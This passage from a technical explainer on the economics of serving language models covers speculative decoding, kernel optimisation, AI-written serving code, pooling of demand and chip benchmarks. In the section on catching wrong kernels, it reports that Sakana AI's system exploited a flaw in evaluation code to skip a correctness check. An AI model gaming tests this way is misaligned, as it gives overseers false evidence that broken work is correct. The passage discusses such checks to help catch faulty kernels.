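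Something similar happened in spring 2026, this time in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. One change, on March 4, lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because the company's tests showed much shorter waits for slightly worse results. Users disliked the trade, and Anthropic reversed it on April 7. Another, on April 16, added an instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but one test in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop in scores, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

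The third change, on March 26, was supposed to save money when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. The cache would have expired by then, so the software was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once to shorten the prompt. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn. Claude became forgetful and repetitive, and because each deletion changed the prompt, the requests that followed missed the cache. Anthropic believes these cache misses are why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Code reviews and automated tests did not catch the bug, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause after it appeared.

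## Faster code and several tokens per pass

An operator can also save money without changing the model's weights, either by generating several tokens per pass or by running the same calculations with faster code. Neither method should change what the model writes, apart from small differences in rounding.

### Speculative decoding

Decode produces only one new token per request in each pass, but a model can check proposed text much faster than it can write it. Given a guess at the next four tokens, the model can process all four in a single pass, as it does with a prompt, and calculate what it would have written at each position. Speculative decoding gets the guess from a source that needs less compute, usually a much smaller draft model.

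*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) sets out the procedure. The draft model writes a few tokens, say four, one after another. The large model then runs one pass over them and computes its own probabilities for those four positions and the next one. The server accepts or rejects the drafted tokens from left to right. At the first rejection, it substitutes a token chosen with the large model's probabilities and discards the rest of the draft. If it accepts all four, it adds a fifth using the probabilities already computed for the next position. With a four-token draft, each pass yields between one and five tokens.

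If a service always picks the most likely token, it accepts a drafted token when the large model would have picked the same one. When a service picks tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, the rule has to preserve those probabilities. If p is the large model's probability for the drafted token and q is the draft model's, then

**chance of accepting the token = the smaller of 1 and p ÷ q**

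After a rejection, the server draws a replacement from the tokens that the draft model underrated, each with probability proportional to p − q. The table shows an example for a sentence that begins "The sky is".

| Next token | Large model (p) | Draft model (q) | Drafted and accepted | Added after a rejection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 60% | 80% | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| clear | 30% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
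| dark | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 10% |

The totals match the large model's probabilities no matter how poor the draft model is. A worse draft model only causes more rejections. In this example the server accepts 80% of drafts, which is the overlap between the two models' probabilities. *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm* (2024) proves that no other accept-or-reject rule of this kind can preserve the large model's probabilities with fewer rejections.

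If each drafted token has the same chance a of acceptance and the draft is k tokens long, then

**expected tokens per pass = 1 + a + a² + … + a^k = (1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)**

The 1 is the token that every pass yields. A second token requires one acceptance, a third requires two in a row, and so on. With a = 0.8 and k = 4, a pass yields 3.36 tokens on average.

Drafting takes time too. If writing one drafted token takes a fraction c of a large-model pass, then

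**speedup = expected tokens per pass ÷ (1 + k × c)**

If drafting each token takes a tenth of a pass, drafting four tokens gives a speedup of 3.36 ÷ 1.4, or 2.4. Drafting six raises the speedup to 2.5, but drafting ten lowers it to 2.3. If the acceptance rate is only 50%, drafting four tokens gives a speedup of 1.4.

### Where the drafts come from

*Speculative Decoding* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared several sources of drafts in vLLM on H100s. For Llama 3 70B, a separate draft model with a billion weights worked best, and each drafting step took about 12.5% as long as a pass of the large model. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, each step of a draft model with 0.6 billion weights took an estimated 37.5% as long as a pass of Qwen3-8B, so drafting three tokens took longer than checking them. On school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B gained much less speed than the Llama model, even though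 the server accepted 81% of the drafts for Qwen3-8B and 75% for the Llama model.

EAGLE-3, which adds a small trained component that takes the large model's internal results as input, did better on Qwen3-8B. For code editing, a method with no draft model was often better still. It searches the earlier text for the last few tokens and proposes whatever followed them.

A separate draft model also needs its own KV cache. In these tests, this increased cache size per token by 10% for Llama 3 70B and nearly 80% for Qwen3-8B. An operator short of memory would have to run smaller batches, reducing the gain.

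Because the draft model can't lower the quality of the answers, operators can compress it heavily. Meta's *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025) reports that storing part of the draft model for Llama 3.3 70B in 4 bits made drafting 17% faster with no loss in accepted tokens. *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding* (2026) argues for judging a draft model more by how many of its tokens the large model accepts than by its general language ability.

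Published acceptance rates are easy to misread. The formula uses the chance that a drafted token is accepted given that all the earlier ones in the draft were, but some papers report the share of all drafted tokens that are accepted. With a = 0.8 and k = 4, an average of 2.36 of the four drafted tokens are accepted, or 59%. Putting 0.59 into the formula would give 2.3 tokens per pass instead of 3.4. The chance of acceptance can also vary with a token's position in the draft. On one set of science questions, Liu and colleagues found acceptance rates of 92% for the first drafted token, 68% for the second and 38% for the third. The model they tested, GLM-4.5-Air, had been released with only one drafting component, trained mainly to predict the first token.

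### Why a full batch shrinks the gain

Checking extra tokens takes almost no extra time while the chip's arithmetic units would otherwise be idle. Batching uses the same idle capacity, as *Scaling LLM Speculative Decoding* (2025) points out. With four drafted tokens, the chip does the arithmetic for five tokens per request and keeps 3.36 of them on average. If arithmetic is already the limit, each token therefore costs about 50% more than it would without drafting, even before counting the draft model's own work.

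The table shows the speedup for the dense 70-billion-weight model from the earlier worked example, with an acceptance rate of 80% and drafting steps that each take a tenth as long as an ordinary pass. The last column is for a service limited by arithmetic even without speculation. A figure below 1 means speculation makes tokens more expensive.

| Drafted tokens | Tokens per pass | One chip, 30 requests | Eight chips, 1,740 requests | Arithmetic already the limit |
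|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.64 | 1.30 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 2.44 | 2.03 | 1.14 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 2.95 | 2.27 | 1.03 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 3.36 | 2.40 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

With 30 requests in a batch, drafting four tokens cuts the cost from 44 cents per million tokens to 18. With 1,740 requests, drafting four tokens raises the cost, but drafting one cuts it from 6.1 cents to 4.7. That is below the 5.4 cents where the cost leveled off as batches grew, because each read of a request's cache now serves more than one token.

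Speculation is therefore most useful to a busy service when contexts are long. At 3.36 tokens per pass, cache reads in the earlier Mistral Large 2 example would fall from $6.06 to about $1.80 per million tokens, excluding the cost of drafting.

Mixture-of-experts models gain little from checking several tokens per pass when batches are very small. By Erdil's formula, checking five tokens for a single user of DeepSeek-V3 would need nearly 15% of the experts instead of 3%, almost five times as much reading for 3.36 tokens. The increase would be smaller if neighboring tokens are routed to similar experts, as they may be. At 100 requests, an ordinary pass already reads nearly all the experts, so the extra tokens add hardly any reading, and the batch is still small enough to leave plenty of arithmetic capacity idle.

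The gain from speculative decoding shrinks as the batch grows, but the batch size at which it disappears differs between studies. Liu and colleagues found that EAGLE's speedup on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 1.73 with one request to 1.21 with 128. They also tested trees, which are drafts that branch into several alternatives. On Qwen3-8B, a tree of 21 tokens gave a speedup of 1.85 for a single request, compared with 1.65 for a chain of three. With 64 requests, the tree was slower than ordinary decoding in every test. In *AgentSpec* (2026), which also used vLLM, EAGLE-3 made a coding agent on Qwen3-8B more than 2.5 times as fast with one request, but speculation became a net loss once the maximum batch exceeded 32. A newer method, from *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026), averages almost five times the speed of ordinary decoding, again with the biggest gains at small batches.

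Meta reports that speculative decoding makes its production system 1.4 to 2 times faster at large batches. Llama 3.1 8B gained more from speculation at large batches than at small ones. Long contexts probably explain part of this, because reading the cache then leaves arithmetic units idle at any batch size. The software also matters. The server uses different drafts at different loads, for example a tree of tokens for a single request and a chain of three tokens for more than one.

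An operator can measure its own break-even point. The system in *JS²* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) times each combination of model and chip at various batch sizes before the server starts, then switches speculation off above the largest batch at which it helped. In the paper's tests, the adaptive modes in vLLM and SGLang, another open-source server, still had overheads of 13.7–34.9% and 4.9–13.2% respectively with speculation disabled, because requests went through the speculative code anyway. A separate code path for ordinary decoding reduced the overhead to 0.6–3.7%. The system also gives priority to agent tasks with few steps left, which shrinks the batch sooner. It completed tasks up to 2.1 times as fast on average as the best alternative, but throughput was about the same, so the operator saved little per token.

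Faster answers don't automatically lower the bill in any case. Kong, Shavit and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving*, estimate the batch size from a rule of queueing theory called Little's Law:

**average requests in progress = requests arriving per second × seconds each one takes**

If ten requests arrive each second and each takes 20 seconds, the server is working on 200 at a time. If speculative decoding halves that time, it works on 100. The operator still pays for the same chips, so it saves money only if it uses the freed capacity to serve more users or gives up some chips.

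### How better kernels save time

A kernel is a program that carries out one step of the model's calculation on the chip, such as multiplying two matrices. The programmer decides which numbers to load into the small memory beside the arithmetic units, what order to use them in, and when to write the results back. These choices can change the speed considerably without changing the arithmetic.

Fusing several steps into one kernel reduces how much data the chip reads from and writes to its main memory. Suppose a layer represents each of 8,000 prompt tokens by 8,192 two-byte numbers, or 131 megabytes in all. If three simple operations run as separate kernels, each reads and writes all of this data, which takes an H100 about 235 microseconds in total. A fused kernel reads the data once, performs all three operations and writes the result once, which takes about 78 microseconds.

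The savings in attention are much larger. In a layer with 64 heads, comparing each of the 8,000 tokens with every other produces about 4 billion scores, which take up 8 gigabytes. Writing them to memory and reading them back would take 5 milliseconds per layer, or 0.4 seconds over 80 layers, while multiplying the whole prompt by the weights takes less than 0.6 seconds. FlashAttention, a kernel design from 2022, works through the scores in small blocks and never writes the full set to memory.

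During decode, even starting the kernels takes noticeable time. At Erdil's figure of 4 microseconds per launch, launches alone would take 3.2 milliseconds per pass in a model with 80 layers and ten kernels per layer. Nvidia's CUDA graphs reduce this time by recording the whole sequence of kernels so that the CPU can start it with a single command.

The CPU causes other delays. In Meta's system, it sometimes stopped to wait for the GPU, which was then idle until the next instructions arrived. Removing these waits shortened the time per token by 8–12%. Letting the CPU do its bookkeeping while the GPU was working gave roughly another 10%. The server also picks among several attention kernels according to the batch size, the size of the draft and the type of chip, because none is fastest in every case.

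Arithmetic can also overlap with communication between chips. If a layer needs 60 microseconds of arithmetic and 40 of communication, doing one after the other takes 100. A kernel that sends each finished piece while it calculates the next can bring the total close to 60.

A faster kernel lowers the total only in proportion to its share of the running time:

**share of total time saved = kernel's share of total time × (1 − 1 ÷ kernel's speedup)**

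Doubling the speed of a kernel that takes 10% of the total time saves 5% of that total. The fused kernel above is three times as fast as the separate ones, but over 80 layers it saves only about 2% of the time needed to process the prompt.

### AI-written serving code

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, then its flagship model, had helped make its own serving cheaper. Sol searched the model's forward pass for work that the chips could do in advance, skip or run in parallel. It then rewrote the production kernels in Triton and Gluon, two open-source GPU programming languages that OpenAI maintains and had trained Sol to use. These rewrites and Sol's broader kernel work produced the 20% cut in serving cost. A cut of that size lets the same chips serve 25% more tokens.

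Sol also ran hundreds of experiments on its own draft model, varying its size, structure and features. It launched the training runs, monitored them and intervened when hardware failed or training became unstable. This work raised what OpenAI calls token-generation efficiency by more than 15%. The formula for tokens per pass suggests that this gain is realistic, since with four drafted tokens, raising the acceptance rate from 80% to 87% would be enough.

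Sol also worked on load balancing. A server can waste capacity if some chips, or some experts within a model, get more work than others. Sol analyzed production traffic, found imbalances that engineers had overlooked and tested new ways to route requests. OpenAI says this "dramatically reduced" the cost of serving.

Sol also tuned settings such as the batch size, how the model is split across chips and how the KV cache is managed. The best values depend on the traffic, including the lengths of prompts and answers and the cache hit rate. Engineers had set these values by "broad heuristics" because there were too many combinations to test. Sol generated and tested configurations for each type of workload.

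The account gives no figure for load balancing or the new settings, and no date or earlier version as a baseline for the 15% and 20% gains. It also doesn't define token-generation efficiency or specify whether the gains apply to the smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna. If the two gains are separate and decode makes up half the cost of serving, together they reduce the total by about 25%. The real saving could be considerably larger, depending on load balancing.

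It is also unclear how much Sol contributed. When OpenAI announced price cuts the next day, it again called the rewriting autonomous, but said it took place "within a human-led process" and that the kernel work "helped reduce" the cost by 20%.

Google DeepMind had reported similar work a year earlier, in May 2025. Its AlphaEvolve system uses language models to propose changes to a program, tests the changes automatically and builds on the best ones. It made a matrix-multiplication kernel for Gemini 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. By the formula above, that kernel accounted for about 5% of the training time. AlphaEvolve also sped up an attention kernel by 32% for a model that Google serves on GPUs, and found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. OpenAI's 20% applies to the entire cost of serving, so it is a much bigger result than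 a 20% gain on one kernel.

OpenAI's agents still often need help with this kind of work, according to later figures from the company. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, examines how well the agents do on research tasks. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that between August 1 and October 18 the agents completed 25% of tasks writing inference and serving code without human intervention. For monitoring training runs, which was part of Sol's work on the draft model, the figure was 79%.

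The 25% is compatible with the July results. An agent that does most of a task but needs one correction doesn't count as a success, although it may have saved an engineer a lot of time. In kernel tuning, the operator can also run many attempts at little expense and needs only one to succeed. If attempts were independent and each had a 25% chance, ten of them would produce at least one success 94% of the time. Attempts at the same problem often fail for the same reason, so the true figure would be lower. The operator also needs tests to identify the good kernel.

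### Catching wrong or slow kernels

The usual test compares a new kernel's output with that of a slower, trusted version on many random inputs. Rounding usually makes the outputs differ slightly, so the test has to allow small differences, and a real mistake can be small enough to pass. Other mistakes appear only at certain input sizes. For example, a kernel that works in tiles of 128 tokens may be correct for 256 tokens but skip the last token of 257.

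OpenAI uses an open-source tool called FpSan (Floating-Point Sanitizer) to help validate the kernels that Sol writes. For AlphaEvolve's attention kernel, Google DeepMind checked every candidate against the original code on random inputs, and human experts reviewed the final version. Besides testing individual kernels, operators also need to test the complete model under production conditions, because the compiler bug that made Claude drop its most likely token appeared only with certain batch sizes and configurations.

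Speed tests can also mislead, because a kernel may look fast on small inputs that fit in the chip's cache, or at sizes that rarely occur in real traffic. Engineers therefore have to time it again inside the full server. OpenAI says it checks that each change improves the whole system as well as an isolated benchmark.

An automated search can also exploit faults in the tests. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its AI system had written kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as standard ones. Outside users soon found that one of them was slower than the standard version. Sakana acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases.

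A bad draft model is harder to notice than a bad kernel because the large model corrects its mistakes, so the answers are just as good but arrive more slowly and cost more. The operator can catch the problem by tracking the acceptance rate, which falls when a change to the large model or the traffic makes the drafts less accurate.

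## Consolidation: pooling users, models, sites and hours

Faster code saves money only if the chips have enough requests to keep them busy. Consolidation means serving the same demand from fewer, fuller deployments by pooling users, models, sites or hours that used to have separate chips. Some of this happens automatically as a service grows.

### Why a bigger service needs less spare capacity

Users send requests at random moments, so an operator needs more places than the average number of requests in progress. If users act independently, that number varies around its average N with a standard deviation of about √N. An operator that covers three standard deviations runs short about 0.1% of the time:

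**places needed = N + 3 × √N**

| Average requests in progress | Places needed | Spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 130 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 1,095 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 10,300 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 100,950 | 0.9% |

A hundred separate services with 100 requests each would need 13,000 places, while a single service with the same users would need 10,300, or 21% fewer. If that single service grew tenfold, it would need only about 2% fewer places per request.

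Real users don't act independently. A news event or one large customer's software can trigger thousands of requests at once. The tests in *JS²* replay two records of real traffic. One, from Microsoft's Azure, averages 152 requests a minute and peaks at 632, though by the rule above it should almost never exceed 189. The other, Qwen-Bailian, averages 359 and peaks at 488, where the rule gives 416.

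Growth doesn't remove swings in demand that all users share. Suppose these swings have a standard deviation of 10% of average demand, on top of the random variation. A service that averages 100 requests in progress then needs 142 places, and one that averages 10,000 needs about 13,000. The bigger service still needs spare capacity equal to 30% of its average demand, nearly all of it because of the shared swings.

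### Daily peaks

The daily cycle is the most predictable swing in demand that users share. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines a 24-hour record of Microsoft's traffic in which the busiest minute had 1.7 times the average load. Doubling the number of users in the same time zones would double both the peak and the average, so the ratio would stay the same.

DeepSeek's service had a gentler daily cycle. It used 278 machines at its peak and 226.75 on average, according to *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview*, DeepSeek AI Insights' copy of the company's own account. Keeping all 278 for the whole day would have raised the bill from $87,072 to $106,752, or 23%. Instead, DeepSeek moved machines to research and training at night, a use that a company that only serves models doesn't have. This gave research and training about 410 more chips on average over the day.

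An operator could rent extra chips for the busy hours, but short rentals cost more per hour. *SkyLB* (Xia, Mao and colleagues, 2025) lists Amazon's price for a machine with eight H100s as $98.32 an hour on demand and $37.56 with a three-year commitment. At those prices, renting on demand is cheaper only for machines that the operator needs less than 38% of the time.

#### Other time zones

Demand in Asia, Europe and America peaks at different hours, so one region can use another's idle chips. Xia and colleagues analyzed part of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Load varied over the day by factors of 2.9 to 32.6 in five individual regions, but their combined load varied by a factor of only 1.29. Buying enough chips for the combined peak would cost 40.5% less than buying for each region's own peak. The saving may be smaller for a large service, because the small samples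 from some regions exaggerate how much their load varies.

They also tested the idea with a small model, simulating American working hours with 120 clients in the United States and 40 each in Europe and Asia. Nine copies of the model that shared work across regions handled about as much as 12 copies that served only their own region, a saving of 25%.

#### Work that can wait

Batch jobs can fill quiet hours, and even the seconds between users' requests. *Valve* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Tencent that runs batch jobs and users' requests on the same chips. When a user's request arrives, the software pauses the batch job in under a millisecond. It resumes the job only after the chip has been free for twice the longest gap between decode passes, so a request interrupts the job at most once. If users' requests need more memory, the software takes some of the batch job's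 KV cache, and the job recomputes the lost part later.

On 8,054 chips, the system raised average GPU utilisation (roughly, the share of time a chip is running something) by 34.6%. The developers equate this with saving 2,170 chips. Users waited less than 5% longer for the first token and less than 2% longer for each later one. An operator can repeat this result only with a large supply of work that can wait.

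Training can also supply such work. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many trial answers, called rollouts, and learns from their scores. Writing rollouts is the same kind of work as serving, and it took over 70% of the time in the training runs that Gao and colleagues measured.

Handing whole chips back and forth is slow, however, because loading a model and starting its software takes tens of seconds, while traffic can jump within a second. Gao and colleagues therefore keep both models on the chip and give the one serving users priority for memory and computing time. Training throughput was 1.3 to 3.3 times that of systems with a fixed set of chips, and the service still met its response-time limits for 99% of requests. The updated weights must also reach the serving chips after every training step. Sending all of them between data centers took up to 145 seconds, so the system sends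 only the weights that have changed.

### Rarely used models

Requests for different models can't share a batch, because each model has its own weights. A model that receives a request every half minute still occupies memory all day, and it usually has at least one chip to itself.

Alibaba Cloud's model marketplace wasted chips on rarely used models. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that 94.1% of its 779 models received only 1.35% of requests but held 17.7% of 30,000 chips, or about 5,300.

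Putting several models on one chip helps only a little. The weights of Alibaba's models average 25 gigabytes, so two or three fit. The operator can instead load a model when a request arrives and remove it when the answer is finished, but answers take long enough that many models are busy at any moment. If requests arrive at random,

**share of models busy = 1 − e^(−requests per second × seconds per request)**

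At Alibaba's averages of 0.037 requests per second per model and 17 seconds per request, about 46% of the models are busy at any moment. A hundred such models would need roughly 46 chips, although they receive fewer than four requests per second in total. One or two chips could handle that rate if all the requests were for a single model.

#### How Aegaeon switches models

The Aegaeon system avoids this limit by switching models in the middle of an answer. When a chip is generating tokens for model A and a request for model B is waiting, the chip works on A for a short turn and copies A's KV cache to main memory. It then loads B's weights and KV cache, generates some tokens for B, and later returns to A. Prefill runs on separate chips, which group requests for the same model to avoid unnecessary switches.

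Users don't notice that models are taking turns on a chip as long as each token is ready by the time it is due. Alibaba's target was one token every 100 milliseconds. A chip that needs 25 milliseconds per token can generate 40 tokens in one second, enough to supply the user for four seconds. It can spend the other three seconds, minus switching time, running other models.

Switching a chip from one model to another used to take up to tens of seconds. Aegaeon keeps the serving software running and replaces only the model. It also manages memory itself and copies caches while the chip does other work. These changes cut the switching time to under a second, and about half the switches took almost no time because the next model's weights were already on the chip.

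In a test with ten decode chips, Aegaeon served 70 models that each received a request every ten seconds on average. Its advantage depends on loose speed targets. When Xiang and colleagues tightened the targets to two seconds for the first token and 20 milliseconds for each later one, Aegaeon did no better than a system that keeps two models on each chip.

#### Where the 82% saving came from

In production, Aegaeon cut the number of H20 chips serving 47 models by 82%, from 1,192 to 213. The models received 0.037 requests per second on average. GPU utilisation ranged from 13.3% to 33.9% across deployments before the change and averaged 48.1% afterward. The team saw no missed speed targets or interruptions in 70 hours of monitoring.

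The method of switching explains only part of this saving, most of which must have come from sharing spare capacity that each model used to hold separately. Of the 47 models, 28 ran on one chip each and 19 on four, so a single copy of every model would take 104 chips. The old arrangement used more than 11 times as many, presumably to cover bursts and failures, and the new one still uses twice as many. An operator that started with two copies of each model, or 208 chips, would have saved almost nothing.

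Alibaba's total cost also falls by less than 82%. If the same saving applied to all the chips that hold rarely used models, it would free about 15% of the 30,000 chips.

#### Sharing memory and putting models to sleep

In *Prism*, Yu, Qiao and colleagues (2025) studied traffic at smaller hosts and on a public testing site, where on average 23–50% of the models were active at once. Their software keeps several models on a chip and moves memory between them in two-megabyte pieces, so a busy model can use the cache space that an idle one doesn't need. If a model stays idle, the software removes its weights as well. Yu and colleagues report savings of up to about half compared with earlier sharing systems.

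In *ModelLess*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimated how much chip time could be freed for other work at the Chinese company Ant Group when models sit idle. They replayed a week of traffic to 1,100 H20 chips that served rarely used models. If each model's chips were released after a minute without requests and the model could restart within five seconds, an average of 417 chips, or 38%, would be free. If restarting took four minutes, less than 8% of chip time would be available, even with the idle period before release tuned for each service, because releasing chips would make most services break their response-time limits.

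The system keeps a sleeping model's weights in main memory and can wake a large model on eight chips from there in about four seconds. The 38% is an upper bound, since it assumes there is always other work to do and any free chips can do it. The borrowed time is also awkward to use because it is unevenly divided. More than half of it comes in periods longer than an hour, but the median period lasts 62 seconds and the owner reclaims each chip about 99 times a day.

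### The cost of keeping old versions

Those 1,100 chips were part of a group of about 4,000. Most of the other chips, around 3,000, served no users. Ant Group kept models on them for later tests and in case it had to return to an earlier version. At an assumed $1 per chip-hour, 3,000 unused chips cost $26 million a year.

Almost all the cost of keeping an idle model loaded is the chip itself. In *The Model Parking Tax*, Vadari (2026) found that doing so adds 26–67 watts of power draw per chip, and that a driver setting can eliminate most of it. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 67 watts cost $59 a year, while renting the chip at $2 an hour costs $17,520.

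Serving an old version of a model to a few remaining users is also expensive. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 needs at least two machines with eight H100s each, which cost $768 a day at $2 per chip-hour. If users of the old version generated 0.1% of DeepSeek's daily output, their tokens would cost $4.57 per million, compared with 52 cents for the service as a whole. Retiring the version would move those users into batches that are already running. They may object, because the new version can behave differently and they would have to retest their own software.

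Model popularity shifts quickly enough to make this a constant problem. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a year of requests to Chutes, a host of open-weight models. Early in the year, most traffic went to DeepSeek-V3-0324 and DeepSeek-R1. Both lost share to newer models such as DeepSeek-V3.2, while the number of models in use on a given day rose from under 100 to over 400, then fell somewhat.

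### Spreading experts over many chips

Scale also helps a mixture-of-experts model by allowing its experts to be spread over more chips. In a small group of chips, each chip holds many experts, has to read nearly all of them in every pass, and has little memory left for users' caches. Adding chips to the group leaves fewer experts on each one, which frees memory for more caches, so each chip can work on more requests per pass.

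DeepSeek runs decode on groups of 144 chips. Each layer has 256 ordinary experts, and DeepSeek duplicates 32 of them to balance the load, making 288. In each layer, a chip holds two of these and one shared expert that every token uses. Prefill runs on groups of 32 chips, with nine ordinary experts per chip in each layer.

The table gives a rough calculation of how the gain tapers off as the group of chips grows. Mazurek and Schreiber estimate that when 32 H100s serve the model, about 20 gigabytes per chip are left for caches. The experts take up another 21 gigabytes per chip, and the table assumes that only this part shrinks as the group grows. Each request's 5,000 tokens of context take up 0.35 gigabytes.

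| Chips in the group | Expert weights per chip | Room for caches per chip | Requests per chip | Requests in the group | Throughput per chip (32 chips = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 21 GB | 20 GB | 57 | 1,800 | 1.0 |
| 64 | 10 GB | 30 GB | 87 | 5,500 | 1.5 |
| 144 | 5 GB | 36 GB | 103 | 14,800 | 1.8 |
| 288 | 2 GB | 38 GB | 109 | 31,500 | 1.9 |

Throughput per chip rises in proportion to the number of requests because the chip reads about the same amount in every pass, with fewer weights and correspondingly more caches. DeepSeek's real groups averaged about 88 requests per chip, close to the 103 in the table.

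The table ignores communication, which is another limit. In Mazurek and Schreiber's model, the network between machines is too slow for 72 H100s running very large batches, so they produce less per chip than 32 would, although in practice 32 chips couldn't hold batches that large. Above 64 chips, the attention weights that every chip stores in full can take up more memory than the experts do. It also becomes harder to spread the experts' work evenly, and the whole group waits for its busiest chip. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol look for such imbalances, among other faults.

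### How much traffic fills a group, and where the gains level off

At the speed DeepSeek reported, a decode group of 18 machines generates about 266,000 tokens per second. DeepSeek's users sent 3.6 input tokens for every output token, so each group needs about 13 more machines for prefill. Together these 31 machines process about 74 million input and output tokens a minute. An operator with less traffic has to use smaller groups or run large ones below capacity.

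Further growth helps mainly because capacity comes in whole groups. Suppose an operator keeps one group in reserve for failures and, on average, has half a group more than it needs. It also keeps spare capacity equal to three standard deviations of demand to cover random variation.

| Groups needed for one model | Tokens per minute | Spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 370 million | 31% |
| 20 | 1.5 billion | 8% |
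| 100 | 7.4 billion | 2% |

Once a service handles roughly 1.5 billion tokens a minute for one model, further growth can therefore lower its cost per token by less than 8%. The threshold depends on the chips, the model and the size of the reserve. Growth does not remove the daily peak in demand. DeepSeek's service handled about 540 million tokens a minute in February 2025, so it could still have lowered its cost per token by growing.

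Google is far above the threshold. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's model APIs were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026, up from 7 billion a year earlier. If all this traffic went to one model in one pool, the growth would have cut the cost per token by only 1–2%.

But Google splits its traffic among several models and regions. If it were divided evenly into 30 pools, such as ten models in three regions each, each pool would have grown from about 230 million tokens a minute to 1.1 billion. By the same rough arithmetic, spare capacity would have fallen from 49% to 11%, and the cost per token by about a quarter. For a very large operator, merging pools can therefore save more than finding new customers.

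### What limits pooling

Contracts or laws require some customers' data to stay in one country or region, which rules out much of the benefit of pooling demand across distant time zones. Amazon's Bedrock can move requests between regions, but Xia and colleagues noted in 2025 that it did so only within a continent, where daily peaks largely coincide.

Reserved capacity has a similar effect. If a customer pays for guaranteed throughput and uses 40% of it, the operator can lend out the rest only if it can take the chips back within seconds.

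Mixing chip types also divides a pool. Different types have different amounts of memory and often need different kernels and settings, so work can't simply move from busy chips of one type to idle chips of another. Even with identical chips, Alibaba runs one Aegaeon pool for models that fit on a single chip and another for those that need four.

Distance between regions adds up to 200 milliseconds of delay, according to Xia and colleagues. That matters little for one answer that takes ten seconds to write, but an agent that makes 30 requests one after another could wait six seconds longer. *WANSpec* (2026) reports three days of measurements across Amazon's regions. One European region was slower during the local day, but even at its slowest, it gave its own users their first token sooner than another continent would have. Later tokens sometimes arrived faster from another continent, which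 makes long answers better candidates for moving than short ones.

Besides adding network delay, moving a conversation can leave its KV cache behind. Nixon and colleagues saw a similar problem within Chutes. One heavy user's requests stayed mostly on one copy of a model under light load, but the router spread them over many copies under heavy load. Each copy then stored its own cache of much the same text, leaving less room for other users' caches.

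When users share a deployment, a failure in it can affect all of them. If one chip in a group of 144 stops, no request in the group can use the experts it held. Assuming each chip fails once in three years, the group would have a failure about every eight days. A single router for all regions would be a greater risk, so Xia and colleagues put one in each region and let a neighboring region's router take over when one fails.

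### Large operators and small hosts

Mazurek and Schreiber argue that speed guarantees favor large operators, because a small deployment that must answer quickly runs especially small batches. The calculations above support this up to a point. An operator that can fill only 32 chips gets a little over half the throughput per chip of one that fills 144, so its tokens cost nearly twice as much. Past about 20 groups, though, a larger operator gains little more from volume alone.

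Small hosts of open-weight models nevertheless stay in business. Over the year that Nixon and colleagues studied, Chutes processed about 73 million tokens a minute across 9,174 models and 315,000 users. It generated about 80,000 tokens per second, less than a third of what one DeepSeek decode group can produce. The data show that a small host can attract users, but not how cheaply it serves them, because they don't include costs or profits.

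LMSYS provides better evidence on cost. Its open-source deployment on 96 chips produced output tokens for about a fifth of the price DeepSeek charged for its chat model. This shows that an outsider with a dozen machines can be efficient if it has enough users to keep them busy. Small hosts can also get some of the benefits of pooling from shared software. Yu and colleagues report that companies already use the open-source memory-sharing part of Prism in clusters totaling more than 10,000 chips.

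A company that runs a large model only for its own staff is worse off than even a small public host. With 100 requests in progress on the 32 chips in the table, each token would cost about 11 times as much as with a full batch, and the chips would be mostly idle at night and on weekends.

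## Comparing chips and measuring what a deployment achieves

The cost per token also depends on which chips an operator uses. Newer chips usually cost more per hour, so a comparison should use the cost per token. For the comparison to be fair, both chips have to run the same model, with prompts and answers of the same length, at the same speed per user. A seller who can choose the speed can make almost any new chip look many times better than the old one.

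### The InferenceX benchmark

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, publishes such measurements in InferenceX, an open-source benchmark launched in October 2025 as InferenceMAX. *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) explains that the firm keeps repeating its tests because new chips bring a jump in speed every year and serving software improves daily. For each combination of model, chip and software, the firm records throughput per chip and speed per user as it raises the number of simultaneous requests. A common test uses prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. By February 2026, a full round of tests used nearly 1,000 chips, according to *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026). Nvidia and AMD provide hardware and help tune the software, and SemiAnalysis sells its own estimates of chip costs and shipments.

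SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* gives these results for one chip at $1.22 an hour, the estimated cost to a large cloud company that owns it. The cost per token at peak throughput is the hourly price divided by the tokens produced in an hour.

| Speed per user (tokens per second) | Tokens per second per chip | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No target (peak throughput) | 2,965 | $0.11 |
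| 30 | 1,388 | $0.24 |
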